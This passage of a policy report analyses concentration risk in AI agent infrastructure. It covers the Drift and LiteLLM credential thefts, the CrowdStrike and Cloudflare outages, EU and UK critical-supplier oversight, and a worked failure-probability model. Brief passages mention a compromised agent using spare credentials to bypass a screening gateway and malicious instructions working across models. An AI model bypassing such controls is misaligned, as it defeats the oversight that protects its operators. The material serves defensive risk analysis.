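Putting credentials in one place makes them easier to manage. Suppose a company has eight programs that each use the same three AI models. If every program has its own key for every model, the company must protect 24 keys. With a gateway, it can keep three model keys in one place and replace them without changing the eight programs, but a thief who gets into the gateway can steal all three.

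Drift concentrated credentials much more than LiteLLM did, because Salesloft held the tokens of all its customers. LiteLLM's developers did not hold the keys of companies that ran their own copies, so the malicious releases had to collect credentials separately on each machine. They took whatever they could read, including database passwords and keys to cloud accounts. One theft from Salesloft reached hundreds of companies, while the attack on LiteLLM reached only those that installed a malicious release.

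The work of recovery fell on different people in the two cases:

| Task | Drift | LiteLLM in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further theft | Salesforce and Google, each for all its own customers | PyPI for new downloads; each organisation for copies already installed |
| Find out who was affected | Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified customers | Each organisation searched its own machines and build records |
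| Cancel the stolen credentials | The platforms that had issued Drift's tokens | Each organisation, for every key the malicious code could have read |
| Replace passwords found in stolen data | Each organisation | Each organisation |

PyPI was a chokepoint only for distributing LiteLLM. It could block downloads of the malicious releases, much as a browser maker can stop accepting a certificate authority's new certificates, but it could not delete the copies that users already had or cancel a stolen Amazon key. SOCRadar found records of data collection until 20:09 UTC on March 24, hours after the releases were no longer available, and suggests that the code was still running on infected machines.

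Finding the copies was also difficult. LiteLLM's developers published scripts that searched build records for the two versions, but each organisation had to run them itself. Some did not know that they used LiteLLM, because another product had installed it. Organisations that found a copy had to delete it and replace their credentials, which the thieves would still have. A small company without security staff might easily have missed one of these steps.

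The March attack did not affect LiteLLM Cloud, the version that LiteLLM's developers host. When researchers later found a way to get past LiteLLM's sign-in check under certain conditions, the developers updated all the Cloud environments before publishing the details (LiteLLM, 2026). Organisations that ran their own copies had to install the update themselves. The developers have since set up a private registry where organisations can get fixes for the most serious flaws before the public release, because attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw.

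However, central control depends on the owner noticing the theft. The attackers used Drift's tokens for at least ten days, compared with about two and a half hours for the LiteLLM releases. Requests with a valid Drift token probably looked much like Drift's normal traffic, and few people outside Salesloft and Salesforce could have spotted the difference. Thousands of machines ran the malicious LiteLLM code, and any of their owners could investigate and warn the others. Open distribution seems to have helped detection in this case, even though it made the clean-up much harder.

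Revoking the tokens centrally saved customers from having to cut off access themselves, but it did not protect data the attackers had already taken. Each Drift customer still had to search its exported support cases for passwords and replace any it found. Customers could check Salesforce's logs, which Google found the attackers had not altered.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

Among other changes after March, LiteLLM's developers separated the steps of their build process, began replacing long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones, and signed their Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the gateway) so users could check their origin. Attackers still got another malicious release onto PyPI on October 21, 2026, and this time also into the Docker image registry.

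In May, the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and take an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The project's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), reports three stolen GitHub tokens in all.

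The malicious release stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. An organisation that took a day to read the announcement and replace its keys was too late to prevent this testing. The release did not affect a private edition for enterprise customers.

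In October, LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have helped. Temporary publishing credentials of the kind LiteLLM adopted after March make it harder to publish with a stolen password, but they can't help much once an attacker controls the official release process. They do not eliminate the attack route entirely, as Mozilla.ai's article had claimed they would. Similarly, a public log of connector versions, like the one for website certificates, could show that LiteLLM had published a new version, but not that the version was malicious.

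Expiry dates would have been more useful. The attacker used the master key at least four months after its exposure, so a key that expired after 90 days would have stopped working by then. Browser makers shortened certificate lifetimes for the same reason. Expiry would have helped less in March, when five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the LiteLLM ones, and it would have done almost nothing for users whose keys the attacker tried within hours.

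The October attack also began with a tool for running agents. Such a tool needs broad access for its agents to change code in many repositories, so its master key was more useful to an attacker than the key to any one repository. A company that gives an agent platform access to its accounts, documents and email creates a similar target. Separate, narrowly limited credentials for each agent would reduce the damage, as long as no single master key unlocks them all.

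### Shared code without a dominant vendor

The LiteLLM attacks did not depend on anyone dominating the gateway market. LiteLLM spread mostly because programmers found it convenient. Since it is free to download, neither a merger review nor a concentration index based on revenue would have shown it to be a risk.

Much of LiteLLM's reach was also indirect. SOCRadar lists DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix among the products that depend on it. These come from different developers and do different jobs, including building agents and monitoring models. A company could have chosen CrewAI for its agents and Arize Phoenix to monitor them, believing it had spread its risk over two suppliers, and received the same malicious library through both. The code in the second malicious release ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if the company never used LiteLLM itself.

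Differences in the installed version protected many LiteLLM users. Organisations can "pin" a library, which means fixing the exact version that their systems install. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in March because it used pinned versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest release, so the rest had some protection even though they used the same product. Pinning can therefore reduce correlated failure without anyone changing vendors.

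Ordinary faults in shared code do not always cause widespread failures. In September 2026, a memory fault in a LiteLLM release repeatedly crashed one enterprise customer's gateway and caused thousands of requests to fail. The crashes happened only when the AI provider kept failing while a database that the gateway relied on was unreachable. Other customers had the same fault in their software but not the same conditions. A malicious release is more dangerous because its author can make sure it works almost everywhere.

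PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes a system ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. This would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM releases, since each was removed within hours. It also delays urgent security fixes, so organisations need a way to make exceptions for those. In March, a crash on a user's machine exposed the malicious code. If every user waited three days, there would be no early users to experience such a crash, and security researchers who scan new packages would have to find the malicious code themselves.

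## The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

Waiting a few days before installing an update works only if the supplier lets its customers wait. Until July 2024, companies that used Falcon, the main product of the security company CrowdStrike, could decide when to install new versions of the program but had little say over when they received its detection rules. That month, one faulty set of rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In November 2025, a faulty file used to detect bots stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare's network. Both outages were caused by products that customers had bought to protect themselves, and neither involved an attacker, unlike the thefts through Drift and LiteLLM.

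### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Attackers often change their methods, so CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules without changing the program. Each rule compares patterns with information about what the computer is doing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20 of them.

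The mismatch caused no harm for almost five months, because every rule of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific pattern in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the rules with a separate tool before releasing them, but it had designed that tool on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values.

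When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps working. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so when it crashed, Windows crashed too. This part also loads early during startup to catch malware that does the same, so many machines restarted, loaded the faulty rules and crashed again.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). That protected computers that had been switched off or offline, but some that were already crashing could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Someone had to start each of these in safe mode, a basic version of Windows, and delete the faulty file by hand. By July 29, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. Unlike Salesforce, which could revoke Drift's tokens centrally,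 CrowdStrike had no central way to repair a computer that would not start.

### A small share of important computers

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft says the disruption was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

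Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage disrupted 124 of America's 500 largest companies, including every airline among the 500, and cost them $5.4 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, and it based its figure on a model rather than company accounts. The figure excludes Microsoft's losses and those of other businesses that depended on these companies.

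Losses varied widely by industry. Claims Journal (2024) reports that they averaged $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. Health care and banking bore 57 per cent of the total loss but earned only 20 per cent of the revenue, so they lost about five times as much per dollar of revenue as the other industries.

CrowdStrike's reach looks large or small depending on which companies one counts. Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 60 per cent of the Fortune 500 were customers, but that the outage affected fewer than 1 per cent of companies with cyber insurance worldwide. Neither number measures criticality, which is how much harm a component's failure would cause. A gateway vendor with 2 per cent of its market adds only 4 points to the concentration index, but its failure could be a national emergency if its customers included a third of a country's hospitals.

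Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for failures at 2,232 American hospitals during the July 2024 outage and found them at 759, or 34 per cent. They identified 1,098 disrupted services, 239 of them directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days.

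Some of these failures may have had other causes. But there were 128 failures in connections to patient records that day, compared with an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks, so coincidence can't explain many of them. The scans could not detect whether staff found a workaround or any patient came to harm.

### The Cloudflare file

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, much as a gateway sits between agents and tools. Its Bot Management product scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. The scoring model depends on a file of "features", the traits it uses to tell the two apart. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to respond quickly to new bots.

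Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions on November 18, which was itself part of an effort to improve security. After the change, the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features and the software had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so its published figures don't quite fit together.)

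Visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours. ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. An IT consultant quoted in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) advises companies never to let one AI vendor become a single point of failure. But a customer that used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with one as a backup for the other, may have had trouble with both.

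The cause was hard to find because only part of the database had the new permissions at first. The network received a good file at some times and a bad one at others, so it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some staff from the tools they needed. Many customers could not sign in to change their settings because the sign-in page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. An administrator could similarly be unable to turn off an agent gateway if the controls for doing so are behind the gateway.

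### Why the usual checks did not apply

Both companies already used staged release for their software. In a staged release, a new version goes first to the company's own staff or a few customers, and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. But the companies did not do this for rule files, which they treated as data and wanted to deliver quickly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says a configuration change normally reached 90 per cent of its servers within seconds.

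Both outages came from a frequently updated data file that went everywhere at once, to software that didn't check it properly. A data file can crash such software just as new code can.

If CrowdStrike had first sent its rules to a random 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The rest would have waited longer for protection against a new kind of attack. That delay is usually worth accepting, though less so when attackers are already using the new method.

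Agent gateways are likely to need similar files, such as lists of blocked tools or patterns that identify malicious instructions. Staged release would catch a bad file that crashes the gateway. It would be much less likely to catch a rule that wrongly lets agents change suppliers' bank details, because nothing would crash and the agents might even finish their work faster. To catch that, the vendor would have to test forbidden requests at each stage and confirm that the gateway still refused them.

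### The remedies and how they fared

CrowdStrike made Falcon check the number of values before reading them, began releasing rules in stages, and let customers choose when and where to receive them. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, Falcon can now also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to safe mode. This addresses the most expensive part of the 2024 outage, repairing computers by hand.

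Millward's list of the companies behind the biggest cloud outages of 2026, published in July, includes Cloudflare but not CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's absence is only weak evidence that its remedies work, because outages as large as the one it caused in 2024 were already rare.

Cloudflare had a second outage on December 5, 2025, before its remedies for the first were in place. Engineers were protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main change gradually, but that change didn't work with an internal testing tool. They turned the tool off with a kill switch that took effect everywhere within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explains that nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered an error that had been in the code for years. About 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Vendors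 of agent platforms should therefore test their stop buttons on every kind of agent before an emergency.

The third outage, on February 20, 2026, came from the repair programme. Cloudflare was automating the risky manual task of removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), a bug made the new software select all the addresses Cloudflare handled for these customers and others like them, instead of only those awaiting removal. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks, or 25 per cent, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Restoring everything took until late that evening.

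Tuber and Trumic note that the program worked through the addresses gradually, which spared most customers. But this was not a staged release with automatic checks, and the program would have continued if nobody had stepped in. The system that could have quickly restored the old settings was not yet in use.

Cloudflare finished the programme in spring 2026. Most of its internal configuration changes now go out in stages and reverse automatically if errors rise. Cloudflare says that a bad bot-detection file like the one in November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. On November 26, 2026, its customer dashboard and some related services partly failed, but security features and stored copies of websites were unaffected, according to a notice reproduced in outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026). This is encouraging because a main aim of the programme was to stop a failure in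 one service from spreading to others, but one partial outage is limited evidence.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a security control stops working, the system around it can fail open and let traffic through unchecked, or fail closed and stop work. Both happened in Cloudflare's November outage. Cloudflare Access, which controls who can enter a company's internal applications, failed closed. Most people who tried to sign in could not, but nobody got in without a check. Cloudflare's email filter partly failed open, since it kept delivering messages but caught less spam.

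Controls can also fail by producing wrong results. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore blocked many real visitors too.

Cloudflare now prefers a safer fallback it calls "fail stale", which means it keeps using the last version that worked. Where that is impossible, it decides for each product whether to fail open or closed. Bot detection fails open, which makes sense because a few hours of extra bots harm most websites less than a few hours offline.

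A gateway that signs in to tools on the agents' behalf, like Alibaba Cloud's, can't fail open, because the agents have no access without it. A company could give its agents spare credentials for emergencies, but then a compromised agent might use them to bypass the gateway at any time. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to disable the gateway.

Failing closed also creates a security risk, because people look for ways around a blocked system. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to ask after the November outage, including whether staff moved work to personal devices or unapproved services and whether temporary workarounds became permanent.

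### A gateway in a hospital and in a marketing department

Suppose a hospital and a marketing department each use a gateway to screen their agents' actions, and the gateway fails for a few hours. Failing open is better if the expected harm from unchecked actions is less than the cost of stopping. The expected harm per hour is the number of actions, times the share that are harmful and that the gateway would have blocked, times the average harm from each. With invented figures:

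| Agents' task | Actions per hour | Harmful share | Average harm | Expected harm per hour | Cost of stopping per hour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: find patient records for staff | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $20,000 | Open |
| Hospital: change medication orders | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | Closed |
| Marketing: draft text for staff to review | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $20 | $500 | Open |
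| Marketing: send messages to customers | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $500 | Closed |

Putting a price on harm to patients is crude, but the table shows why neither organisation should have one setting for everything. The marketing agents' work is less important, so the department loses little by holding its messages until the gateway is back instead of letting the agents carry on. The hospital has a harder choice because both delays and mistakes can injure people.

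During a gateway outage, the hospital could continue to allow record searches using the last permissions the gateway had confirmed. An employee who had just left the hospital might keep access for a few extra hours, so the saved permissions should expire soon.

Failing closed, which stops agents from changing medications, is tolerable only if doctors and nurses can enter the orders themselves. At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, the CrowdStrike outage crashed 45,000 computers and staff had to use paper. Its head of preparedness guessed that half of them had never really worked on paper before, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. The hospitals have since added prompts to their paper forms and trained staff to use computers that regularly save important records for when the network is down. Hospitals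 that give more of this work to agents will need to keep practising without them, or failing closed will do more harm every year.

The gateway's vendor can't make these choices well for its customers, because the right choice depends on what each tool does and who can take over the work. If most customers keep the vendor's default, one crash could stop all their agents at once or let them all act unchecked.

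## Financial rules for critical technology suppliers

Financial regulators already try to identify suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once. The European Union and the United Kingdom now supervise some of these suppliers directly. By early December 2026, neither had included a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though several of the suppliers they supervise sell agent platforms.

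### How the EU decides which suppliers are critical

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It sets common rules for managing technology risk, reporting incidents, testing systems and dealing with suppliers. It also lets three EU authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, supervise a supplier that they designate as critical. The securities authority, ESMA, outlines the process in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025):

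1. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). The register shows which suppliers support critical or important functions, such as payments.
2. The three authorities collect data from these registers.
3. Together with national regulators, they assess how critical each supplier is.
4. They notify the suppliers they consider critical, and each supplier can send a written response before the final decision.

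*DORA* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists the assessment's four criteria: the damage a large failure would cause, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, how heavily each part of the financial sector relies on it, and how easily customers could replace it. These criteria take account of criticality, which the concentration index leaves out.

On November 18, 2025, the authorities designated 19 suppliers. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and SAP, all of which sell software for agents. The others are data-centre operators, telecoms companies, consultancies, outsourcing firms, and suppliers of financial data and software such as Bloomberg. The list gives only company names, so it is unclear how closely supervisors will examine products such as Agent 365.

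One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, investigate and inspect the supplier, and issue recommendations, and DORA allows financial penalties in some circumstances, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A supplier that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, and the authorities can make its refusal public. As a last resort, regulators can require financial firms to suspend or stop using the service.

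The last resort, a ban, is hardest to use against the suppliers it covers, because the authorities chose them partly for being difficult to replace. Browser makers faced the same problem with Symantec. Inspections and publicity will probably influence these suppliers more than the threat of a ban.

### The UK's first four designations

The UK regime began with a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. The committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). A 2023 law then gave the Treasury the power to designate "critical third parties".

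The rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but they bind a supplier only after it is designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). They therefore applied to no supplier for 18 months, until the first four designations, of the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026.

All four corporate groups are also on the EU list, but the UK regime works somewhat differently. A government ministry designates suppliers, usually on a financial regulator's recommendation. The regulators can then make binding rules for the supplier, whereas EU overseers issue recommendations. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that oversight covers only the systemic services a supplier provides to finance. Microsoft's designation therefore doesn't automatically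 bring all its agent products under supervision.

The UK list may grow, since the law sets no limit on its length. Earlier in 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate both AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The banking trade body UK Finance notes that the Bank of England expects important technology suppliers to be resilient whether or not the Treasury has designated them.

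### Official warnings about shared AI suppliers

The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out three scenarios for how AI could change cyberattacks on finance. Shared suppliers are a danger in all of them:

- In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but financial firms may come to rely on a handful of AI developers to find and fix flaws in their software.
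- In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but a break-in at a common supplier disrupts several institutions at once. A supplier that shuts down a shared service as a precaution could have the same effect.
- In the worst case, attackers exploit similar flaws at many firms, and suppliers can't help all their affected customers at the same time.

The committee attached no probabilities to these scenarios. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pays more attention to agents. It says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups, and that AI is tying financial firms together through common technologies and providers. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), from the same month, says that heavy reliance on a small cluster of suppliers increases operational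 risk.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that the board had already reached similar conclusions to the Bank of England's committee, which warned in 2025 that concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure could create systemic risk. The board can make recommendations, but it can't designate a supplier as critical.

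EU officials have come closest to acting on these concerns. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, they indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps lead DORA oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, according to Business Quarter. The officials gave no timetable.

### A loan agent with three suppliers

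Suppose an EU bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. The bank buys the agent platform from one company, and the platform sends its requests through a second company's gateway to a third company's model. The bank has a contract only with the platform company.

DORA covers all three links in principle. Shelby points out that an AI system that supports a financial service counts as ICT. The register must also include important subcontractors if the service supports a critical or important function, and the authorities can consider indirect reliance when they assess a supplier. In practice, the bank needs the platform to tell it who those subcontractors are.

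| Supplier | Would the register show it? | Could the EU designate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Yes, because the bank has a contract with it | Yes, if enough important firms depend on it; several platform vendors are already on the list |
| Gateway | Only if the bank classes lending as critical or important and the platform names the gateway company | Yes in principle, but a small vendor is unlikely to qualify |
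| Model | On the same conditions as the gateway, or if the bank buys the model directly | Yes, and officials expect some model developers to qualify |

The gateway is the easiest part to miss in a register of suppliers, because the register lists companies rather than shared code. If the platform ran its own copy of LiteLLM, there might be no gateway company to list or designate, even though a malicious LiteLLM release could expose the credentials of every bank on the platform.

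Registers that omit subcontractors can also hide how concentrated the market is. If 100 banks were spread evenly across ten platforms that all used the same model, registers listing only direct contracts would show no supplier serving more than ten banks. If four of the platforms also named their model developer, the developer would appear to serve 40 banks, even though a failure there could affect all 100.

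Even a complete register would not show whether the agent was making good decisions. Shelby describes a credit model that keeps responding on time while its decisions become less accurate, because the bank has taken on a new group of customers. UK rules require firms to set a limit on how much disruption an important service can tolerate, but a limit based on downtime would not reveal this problem. If a developer changed a model that many banks used, their loan agents could all get worse on the same day without any outage. Shelby recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before they treat it as failed.

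The knowledge needed to prevent such a failure is also spread across companies. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while a customer such as a bank knows how it will use a model but may be unaware of those weaknesses. Some faults appear only when the companies' products are combined. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate the companies supplying its AI according to what they know and control. Microsoft helped fund the research, but the proposal could add to Microsoft's duties, so the funding is only a weak reason to discount it.

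### Supervising a hub

Under direct supervision, supervisors accept that banks will share a few suppliers and try to make those suppliers more reliable. An inspector could check whether a gateway vendor releases its rule files in stages, whether its stop buttons work on every kind of agent, and how quickly it can revoke stolen tokens. A single bank may lack the bargaining power to make a large vendor answer these questions, but an improvement a supervisor secures can protect all the vendor's customers.

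Supervising suppliers only helps if supervisors choose the right ones. The EU published its list on the same day as Cloudflare's large outage, and neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike was on it. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, also contrasts the list with disruptive incidents at companies that were not on it. The authorities update the list every year, but agent products can become important faster than that. Supervising suppliers also does not address many failures. The first annual figures under DORA, reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), imply that about two-thirds of failures had causes other than third parties.

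*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some risk managers doubt EU regulators will have much control over American cloud companies. The EU designated European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but engineers elsewhere may design and update the shared software. Cooperation between regulators helps a little, and EU and British authorities agreed in January 2026 to work together on supervising critical suppliers.

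Supervision may also favour large vendors. A compliance cost of $3 million a year would be 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 3 per cent for one with $100 million. Regulators mostly designate large companies, which then have to pay annual oversight fees and name a legal entity to deal with the authorities. But banks remain responsible for the risks from all their suppliers, so a small agent platform may have to answer detailed security questions from every bank it wants to sell to.

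Large vendors can also use supervision as a selling point. Morgan Lewis expects designated suppliers to argue that direct oversight should reassure their customers. That may be one reason AI companies are interested in joining the framework. If cautious banks come to prefer supervised suppliers, the framework could increase the concentration it is meant to manage.

### Making it easier to leave

The other policy is meant to reduce dependence by making suppliers easier to replace. The EU Data Act, adopted in 2023, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and phases out the fees for leaving. A hosted agent platform would probably count as a cloud service under the act. SAP's commitments on support contracts have a similar aim, though they came from a competition case.

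Easier switching would also strengthen supervision, since regulators could more credibly tell banks to stop using a supplier. But a right to export data removes only some of the obstacles to switching. A bank would still have to show that the new agent made sound lending decisions, which could take months. Compatible interfaces also weaken security if they lead companies to connect more services and issue more access tokens, as the theft from Drift illustrates.

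DORA requires banks to have exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. An untested plan is weak evidence that a bank can leave its supplier. The substitute model might handle the bank's prompts incorrectly, or the new platform might lack a connector to the bank's loan records. Reviewing the plan on paper would probably miss both problems, but running past loan applications through the substitute could reveal them.

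A successful test at one bank doesn't show that many banks could leave a vendor together. In a market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, if the largest vendor failed, the other three would have to take on two-thirds more business. They might not have enough computing capacity or staff to help so many new customers at once.

Supervision is the better tool against sudden failures, because a bank can't move its loan agent to a new platform during a three-hour outage. Rules on switching are more useful when a supplier raises its prices, lets its product deteriorate or refuses to fix a known weakness. Finance probably needs both, but the rules on switching will do little for stability unless regulators test whether many firms can switch at the same time. The Bank of England is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and expects to put more weight on disruption at several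 firms at once. In one useful exercise, a group of banks would switch off the same model on the same day and try to keep lending, using a substitute model or staff who can still assess loans themselves.

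## When one shared control point lowers risk: a worked model

Financial regulators worry that firms sharing a supplier will fail together. But in the certificate cases, a few browser makers improved security at hundreds of other organisations. A simple calculation can compare the two effects. There are no good published failure rates for agent platforms, so the probabilities below are invented, and their ratios matter more than their absolute values.

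### Vendors that fail independently

Suppose each customer uses exactly one gateway vendor. In any year, each vendor has a probability *p* of a serious failure, such as a long outage or a break-in, that affects all its customers. Vendors fail independently of one another. *H* is the concentration index on its 0 to 1 scale (0.1 for ten equal vendors, 1 for a single vendor), and *X* is the share of customers affected that year.

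The expected value of *X* is *p*, whatever *H* is. If *p* is 5 per cent, a customer has a one-in-twenty chance of trouble whether it shares its vendor with everyone or with a tenth of the market. What changes is the variance of *X*, which measures how widely it swings around its average. A vendor with market share *s* contributes *s*²*p*(1 − *p*), and these contributions add up to:

variance of *X* = *p*(1 − *p*)*H*

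Concentration therefore doesn't change the average loss, but it makes the losses happen at the same time. With a single vendor, no one fails in 19 years out of 20, and everyone fails in the remaining year.

Bunching is worse if harm grows faster than the share of customers hit. When a tenth of hospitals lose their agents, the others can take some of their patients, but nobody can help when all of them fail. A simple way to represent this is to let harm equal *X*², so that doubling the share hit quadruples the harm, and a failure that hits everyone counts as 1. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so:

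expected harm = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*H*

Ten equal vendors with *p* at 5 per cent give 0.0025 + 0.00475 = 0.00725. For a single vendor the formula reduces to *p*, or 0.05. The single vendor does better than the ten only if its failure probability is below 0.725 per cent, about a seventh of each of theirs. If harm also grows in proportion to the length of a failure, the single vendor could instead match the ten by failing half as often and recovering about three and a half times as fast.

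The required improvement is 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*H*). For rare failures this approaches 1/*H*, so when *p* is 0.1 per cent, the single vendor would have to be almost ten times safer.

### How harm grows

The choice of *X*² drives these results more than any other assumption. With *p* still at 5 per cent for each of the ten vendors:

| What the harm depends on | Expected harm with ten vendors | Failure probability at which one vendor does equally well |
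|---|---|---|
| The share of customers hit | 0.05 | 5% |
| The square of that share | 0.00725 | 0.725% |
| Whether a failure hits more than half of customers | 0.0000028 | 0.00028% |
| Whether it hits anyone at all | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row fits a theft in which each customer's loss affects only that customer. A single vendor then lowers risk if it is at all safer than each of the ten. The third row fits a payment system that keeps working until half of it fails, and there a single vendor would have to be about 18,000 times safer. In the last row, one break-in anywhere does all the damage, for example because every vendor holds a copy of the same secret. Ten vendors give an intruder ten chances, so a single vendor would be better even if it were several times more likely to be breached than each of them.

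Insurers have to consider this because their business depends on customers not all claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each. At a *p* of 5 per cent, it expects to pay $50 million a year, however the companies are spread across vendors. The standard deviation, or typical swing, is about $7 million if the companies fail independently, $69 million if they are spread over ten vendors and $218 million if they share one. The insurer has to hold enough capital to cover a bad year, so it needs more when its customers share vendors.

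In practice, insurers mostly avoid the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers exclude large outages at the developers of the underlying models and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Companies therefore have the least cover for failures that affect everyone. The paper also suggests that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw, as they did from terrorism cover after September 11, 2001. That estimate is speculative, and Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject. The exclusions are better evidence of the risk, because insurers give up business by writing them.

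### A shared component underneath

The ten vendors may all depend on one library, model or cloud provider, as several products depended on LiteLLM. Let *q* be the probability that this component fails and takes every vendor down with it. Then:

expected harm = *q* + (1 − *q*)[*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*H*]

With *q* at 1 per cent and *p* at 5 per cent, the harm is 0.0172 with ten vendors and 0.0595 with one. Having ten vendors instead of one now cuts the harm by a factor of about three and a half, down from seven. The shared component accounts for more than half of the harm with ten vendors, and adding more vendors could not bring the total below about 0.0125.

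Starting from ten vendors, halving *q* reduces expected harm to 0.0122, while doubling the number of vendors reduces it only to 0.0148. Money spent on maintaining a common library could therefore reduce harm more than a successful antitrust case. A single vendor that wrote its own replacement for the component would also have an easier threshold to meet. Its total failure probability would need to be below 1.72 per cent, about a third of each rival's own 5 per cent.

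Trout and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of deployments to three model developers, so *H* for models is at least 0.21, however many agent platforms there are. They add that most companies building AI applications keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. This lowers *q* for outages, but it is less useful if the same malicious instruction works on both models.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

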